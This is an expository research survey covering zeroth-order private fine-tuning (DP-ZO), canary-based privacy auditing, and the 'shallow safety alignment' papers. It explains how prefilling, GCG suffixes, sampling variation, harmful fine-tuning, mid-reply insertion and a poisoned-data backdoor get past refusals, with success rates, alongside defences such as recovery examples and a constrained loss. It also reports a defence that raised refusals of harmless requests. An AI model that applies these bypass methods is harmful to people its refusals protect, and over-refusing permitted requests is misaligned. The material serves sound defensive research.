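The standard private training method, DP-SGD, needs a separate gradient for every record, which takes a great deal of memory when a model has billions of parameters. In *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, released in January 2024, Tang, Panda and colleagues describe DP-ZO, a method that doesn't compute gradients.

At each step, the software draws a random direction z, with one entry for each parameter. It moves the parameters θ a small distance φ along z and measures the model's error L on each record. Then it moves them the same distance the opposite way and measures again. For a batch of B records, the step size is

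s = [ Σ clip( L(θ + φz; xᵢ) − L(θ − φz; xᵢ) ) + noise ] / (2φB),

and the new parameters are θ − η·s·z, where η is the learning rate. If the error is higher on the plus side, s is positive and the model moves to the minus side.

The direction z is random and does not depend on the data, so only s, the one number the records affect, needs noise. Suppose four records give differences of 0.06, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.40, and the cap is 0.10. Clipping reduces the last to 0.10, so the sum is 0.17. If the noise is −0.05, the sum becomes 0.12 and the model takes a shorter step in the same direction. If the noise is −0.20, the sum becomes −0.03 and the model steps in the opposite direction.

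Tang and colleagues tested DP-ZO on OPT-13B, fine-tuning less than 1% of the model's parameters on 1,000 SQuAD examples. The model scored 46.2 before fine-tuning and 86.9 after fine-tuning without privacy. With DP-ZO, it scored 83.9 at ε = 4, 82.3 at ε = 1 and 80.1 at ε = 0.5. DP-SGD scored about the same as DP-ZO at ε = 1, with 82.1. The loss from privacy was smaller in larger models, falling from 5.7 points with 1.3 billion parameters to 3.4 with 66 billion.

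DP-ZO needs much less memory than DP-SGD. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters and inputs of 2,048 tokens, DP-ZO used 15.6 GB, while all four versions of DP-SGD ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor. With standard memory-saving techniques, DP-ZO needed 6.2 GB, and DP-SGD still exceeded 8 GB.

DP-ZO also makes a stricter privacy guarantee practical. Setting δ = 0 removes the small chance that the guarantee fails, but the noise this requires ruins training when a gradient has millions of entries. At ε = 4 and δ = 0, DP-ZO scored 73.5 on SQuAD, while DP-SGD scored about 47, barely better than no fine-tuning.

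DP-ZO's main weakness is that it gains little from more data. On QNLI at ε = 3, it reached 79.3% accuracy with 10,000 examples and only 79.9% with all 104,743. Over the same range, DP-SGD rose from 80.5% to 87.4%. A random direction gives only a rough estimate of the gradient, and more examples don't remove that limitation. DP-ZO therefore suits developers with small private datasets or little memory, while those with large datasets and ample memory have reason to prefer DP-SGD.

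*DPZero* (2023) developed the same idea independently. It draws its random directions slightly differently, and when Tang and colleagues tried that version on OPT-13B, it scored almost the same as their own.

### Auditing with canaries

Researchers use membership inference to estimate how much a model leaks. They guess from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. In a typical audit, the auditor creates test records called canaries, adds a random half to the training data and holds back the rest. If the trained model predicts the inserted canaries better than the others, it has leaked information about them.

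Differential privacy limits how accurate such guesses can be, so accurate guesses set a minimum for ε. Let TPR be the share of inserted canaries that the auditor detects and FPR the share of held-back canaries that the auditor wrongly flags. Then

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

For example, detecting 20% of the inserted canaries with 1% false positives implies an ε of at least 3.0, ignoring δ and sampling error. A low bound doesn't show that a model is safe, because better canaries or a better attack might raise it.

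Earlier audits of language models used simple canaries, such as random sequences of tokens, and produced low minimum estimates of privacy leakage. Much of a model's error on a random sequence is unrelated to whether it trained on that sequence, which hides the small effect of training. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) introduced canaries that give a clearer signal. Tang and colleagues tested DP-ZO with a version in which each canary contains a new token added to the model's vocabulary. No other text contains this token, so the model can learn where it belongs only from the canary.

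When Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the new canaries raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a 1% false positive rate. By the formula above, with the same simplifications, the minimum ε rises from about 1.4 to 3.9.

For a model trained with a guaranteed ε of 4, the audit measured an ε of about 1. The true leakage could lie anywhere between the two. At a 1% false positive rate, an ε of 4 would allow an attacker to detect up to about 55% of the inserted records, about 20 times as many as an ε of 1. Even so, Panda and colleagues describe this as the first useful audit of language model training that doesn't require training comparison models, inserting artificial gradients or inspecting the model at every step.

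The records affect only one number per step in DP-ZO, so Tang and colleagues used the audit to check whether the method needs its noise. The table shows how well the attack separated inserted canaries from those not inserted. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Guaranteed ε | DP-ZO | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 58.8 | 71.9 |
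| None (no noise) | 71.4 | 100.0 |

Without noise, training through random directions leaked less than ordinary training but still far more than chance. At the same ε, DP-ZO leaked less than DP-SGD in this test, so two methods with the same privacy guarantee can leak different amounts in practice.

An audit's reliability also depends on whose risk the canaries represent. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off. Canaries unlike the real data can give a strong signal and show the risk to the most exposed records, but they may be poor evidence of the risk to an ordinary customer's emails. Canaries that resemble the real data are better evidence of that risk, though they may be harder to detect. The paper generates its canaries by sampling from a language model at high temperature, which makes the text less predictable and avoids the need to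 write it by hand.

An auditor can also insert the same canary several times to estimate the risk to a secret that a small group shares, such as a password that appears in several people's messages. Repeating real messages instead would put their writers at greater risk. The 2026 paper adds a way to audit synthetic data (text that a fine-tuned model generates), which can leak private records even if the company never releases the model.

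## Shallow safety alignment and fine-tuning, 2024–2026

In Panda's best-known paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety alignment, the training that makes a chatbot refuse, mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model aligned this way refuses reliably when it writes its own opening, but often complies if something gets it past those first tokens.

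The paper credits precedents for the idea. Other researchers had noticed that aligned and base models differ less as a reply goes on, and some jailbreaks already exploited this. Qi and colleagues, who released the paper's first version in June 2024, used the idea to explain several kinds of attack and to design two defences.

### Evidence that alignment is shallow

On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with refusal openings like these and let the models continue. The table shows how often the resulting replies were harmful.

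| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had learned from ordinary text, where people who write "I cannot fulfill" rarely go on to help. Alignment training can therefore get most of its effect just by making such phrases likely.

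That shows a shortcut exists, but not that actual alignment training relies on it. To check, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They measured the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model at each token of these answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

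The aligned models' behaviour fits this pattern. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. About four in ten replies still didn't count as harmful, though this may be partly because GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted.

### Why training takes the shortcut

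The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a base model opens with a compliant phrase 70% of the time and then completes the harmful answer 90% of the time, for a total of 63%. If alignment lowers the probability of the compliant opening to 0.1% but leaves the probability of completion at 90%, the total drops to 0.09%. Ordinary safety tests measure only the total, but if someone can write the opening themselves, the model will still complete the harmful answer 90% of the time.

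Training does little to lower the probability that the model will continue a harmful answer once it has started one. The example conversations that people write for fine-tuning don't include answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Methods that reward or penalise the model's own replies also do little to train this recovery, because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

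Several jailbreaks work by changing the opening of the model's reply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening directly. GCG, the text attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a string to add to the request. The search usually aims only to make an agreeable opening likely, and the model supplies the rest. An attacker can also vary the temperature and sample many replies until one starts without a refusal.

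Fine-tuning permanently changes the probabilities a model assigns to the first tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The aligned model had given the first few tokens of the harmful answers very low probabilities, so the gradients were largest at those tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

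Harmless data can do similar damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to summarise dialogues, the attack success rate reached 22.1% within ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. They suggest that the aligned model was very confident in stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the summaries lacked, and that the large corrections to these openings may also have disturbed its refusals. The early timing of the damage supports this hypothesis.

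### Recovery examples

The first remedy trains the model on cases the shortcut doesn't cover, using recovery examples that contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Human writers don't produce such examples because the refusal may start mid-sentence, which makes the text read oddly.

Qi and colleagues made 256 sets, each containing a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the training examples had no harmful start, and the rest started with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep the model useful. The table compares attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

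| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Five-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request disguised as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The gains were largest against prefilling, which most resembles the training examples. GCG still worked about half as often as before, but these figures average the three most successful of ten searches, so they reflect a strong attacker. Deeper alignment helped less against the code attack, which relies on unfamiliar input. According to the paper, shallow alignment doesn't explain every vulnerability.

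The length of the harmful starts used in training also matters. When they were at most five tokens long, a 40-token prefill still succeeded 41.8% of the time. When they were up to 100 tokens long, even a 160-token prefill succeeded only 6.7% of the time, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the lengths in the training data.

Adding recovery examples made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests barely changed. Meta hadn't released the data and methods it used to align Llama-2, so Qi and colleagues could only train the finished model on recovery examples. They expect that using them throughout alignment would work better.

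### A loss that protects the opening

Recovery examples made harmful fine-tuning less effective but didn't stop it. The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. The constrained loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at token position t by a weight

w_t = 2σ(β_t · Δ_t), with Δ_t = ln π_aligned(y_t) − ln π_current(y_t),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the two π terms are the probabilities that the original aligned model and the model in training give to the training token y_t. The number β_t sets how strict the constraint is at that position.

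At the start the two models are identical, so Δ_t is 0 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If training makes a token ten times more likely, Δ_t falls to about −2.3. With β = 2, the weight then drops to about 0.02, which almost stops further change. With β = 0.1, it only drops to 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

They compared this pattern with uniform settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The second column shows attack success after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the third shows accuracy after separate fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

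| Constraint | Attack success | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Weak throughout (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong throughout (β = 2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Protecting five tokens was enough to block most of the attack, further evidence that refusals depend on the opening tokens. Llama scored 25.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and the constraint reduced its improvement from fine-tuning by about a quarter, while Gemma improved as much as it did without the constraint. The loss function also worked against a backdoor planted through poisoned fine-tuning data. For Llama, it cut the attack success rate on requests with the trigger from 90.9% to 10.9%.

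Part of the benefit comes from warming up the learning rate. The constrained runs raised it gradually over the first ten steps, because the weight starts at 1 and the first few steps could otherwise break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. The paper's main comparison used ordinary fine-tuning without warm-up, but an appendix tests the warm-up and the constraint separately. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attack success was 89.4% with warm-up alone, 29.1% with the constraint alone and 4.6% with both.

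On the harmless dialogue summaries, however, warm-up alone cut attack success from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone cut it only to 23.1%. Using both brought it to 3.2%. Warm-up might therefore be enough for a company worried only about accidental damage from data like this.

The defence works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning loss. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can apply the defence, but someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it with the ordinary loss.

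### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

Accidental damage to refusals is one example of a model losing old abilities as it learns new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the parameters, so a new task can overwrite an earlier one. In *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024) proposed a method, LoTA, that trains only a small part of the model. LoTA first extracts a sparse task vector, a record of how fine-tuning changes each parameter, with most entries set to zero. It then trains only the parameters with nonzero entries.

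Panda and colleagues report that LoTA outperformed both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. The tasks included instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and summarisation. Models trained with LoTA also kept their performance after later training on other tasks, and the researchers could merge models trained for very different purposes.

Panda and colleagues presented LoTA at a workshop on AI safety. LoTA might help to preserve refusal if refusal is treated as an earlier task. But results on forgetting don't show that a model would withstand harmful examples, which train directly against refusal, and an attacker with the model's parameters could fine-tune it without LoTA.

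### Is depth the right goal?

Later researchers have mostly accepted that alignment is shallow but disagreed about the implications. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a second explanation for the shortcut in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. After "I cannot fulfill your request", even a base model can predict much of the rest of a refusal.

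Training changes a prediction little when the model already gives the correct token a high probability. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the tokens that continue it are already likely, so the opening receives most of the correction even when the training data contain the whole reply.

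Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction is at most C√(2ε), where C is a constant. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the probability rises sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, where √(2ε) is 1 and the bound no longer restricts anything. The measurements fit the explanation, but the proof applies to text that is more predictable than real refusals.

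Lyu and colleagues tested another attack based on the same tendency. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short harmful passage and asked the model to continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that deeper alignment alone is not enough, and that a model should learn to recover from harmful text anywhere in its reply.

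They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways: on plain refusals, on recovery examples, and on refusals that follow the most damaging of 32 possible insertions. The table gives attack success for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Further training | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 | Prefill, 25 | Prefill, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
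| Recovery examples | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The first row supplies a comparison missing from the 2024 paper. Adding more refusals alone left the model highly vulnerable, so the benefit of recovery examples must come from their harmful starts. Lyu and colleagues say recovery training "transfers poorly" to insertions, but it still cut the insertions' success rate by about three-quarters at 25 tokens. Their version of recovery training was narrower than the original because every harmful start was 50 tokens long. Training on insertions worked much better than recovery training against insertions, but no better against prefilling. The pattern was broadly similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

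An attacker who can write into the middle of a reply can usually also write its opening, so the insertion attack matters most for models that have already had recovery training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested much longer prefills than Qi and colleagues had. After 500 tokens of harmful text, models with deep alignment refused only about 40% of the time. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states still detected the harm almost every time, even after 2,500 tokens.

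Other researchers have looked for shallowness inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites findings that 50 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) control safety behaviour in Llama models, and that changing one neuron can be enough to bypass it. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers switched off the neurons most important for reasoning in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and concluded that safety alignment doesn't depend on deep reasoning. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that such explanations remain hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

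There are other ways to deepen alignment besides recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, starting with the pairs that the model already handled best. The models were versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with the refusals removed. Across five jailbreaks, attack success was on average 16.5 percentage points lower than with the same kind of training in random order, and the effect reached beyond the first few tokens. *SafeThinker* (2026) uses a separate gateway that first assesses each request, then decides whether to refuse it, answer it or watch the reply as the model writes it.

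*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses shallowness as a defence. If the opening of a reply determines the rest, a developer can train the model to begin with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. Qi and colleagues found something similar when they supplied refusals to base models.

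The method targets attacks spread over several messages. On five sets of such conversations, training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. An attacker who can prefill the reply could presumably write in the decision to comply, so the defence suits services that don't allow prefilling.

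### Reasoning models

Qi and colleagues tested models that answer immediately. Reasoning models write out their thinking first, which might give them time to notice a harmful request and change course. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and found that the models rarely changed course.

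They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier picked out the one it would refuse 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted refusal poorly, so the information was in the model's internal state but not yet in the text.

Ri and colleagues also stopped the models' thinking a fifth of the way through and sampled several final answers from that point. The answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse, and more thinking seldom changed the outcome. Turning thinking off left the result the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where thinking did change the result, it made no model better overall. With thinking on, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while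 GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

An early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Unlike the KL curves, the experiments don't measure how much alignment changed the model's predictions at each token. But they are evidence that thinking before answering doesn't by itself make safety alignment deep, at least in open models of up to about 20 billion parameters.

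### Safety as user control

Panda equates safety with control over a system and, on a personal website, describes the safety research as a study of how users can exercise that control. The 2024 paper presents prompting, prefilling, changing the sampling settings and fine-tuning mainly as methods of attack, while the website presents them as ways for users to control their systems. In the website's terms, the paper found that users can easily remove the alignment with the methods they use to control a system.

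Later papers give users or developers more deliberate controls. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Neel Jain, Panda and colleagues trained a model to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer, with separate tokens for five kinds of refusal. An operator can use these tokens to adjust how often the model refuses without retraining it. In *DynaGuard* (2025), Monte Hoover, Panda and colleagues built a guardian model that checks text against user-written rules and explains any violation. *AdaGuard* (2026) extends this approach to AI agents and tries to identify every rule an agent has broken.

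Panda's published statements on safety are brief. Panda's website doesn't cover what should happen when a user wants a system to do something that would harm others, which is the case safety alignment exists to handle.
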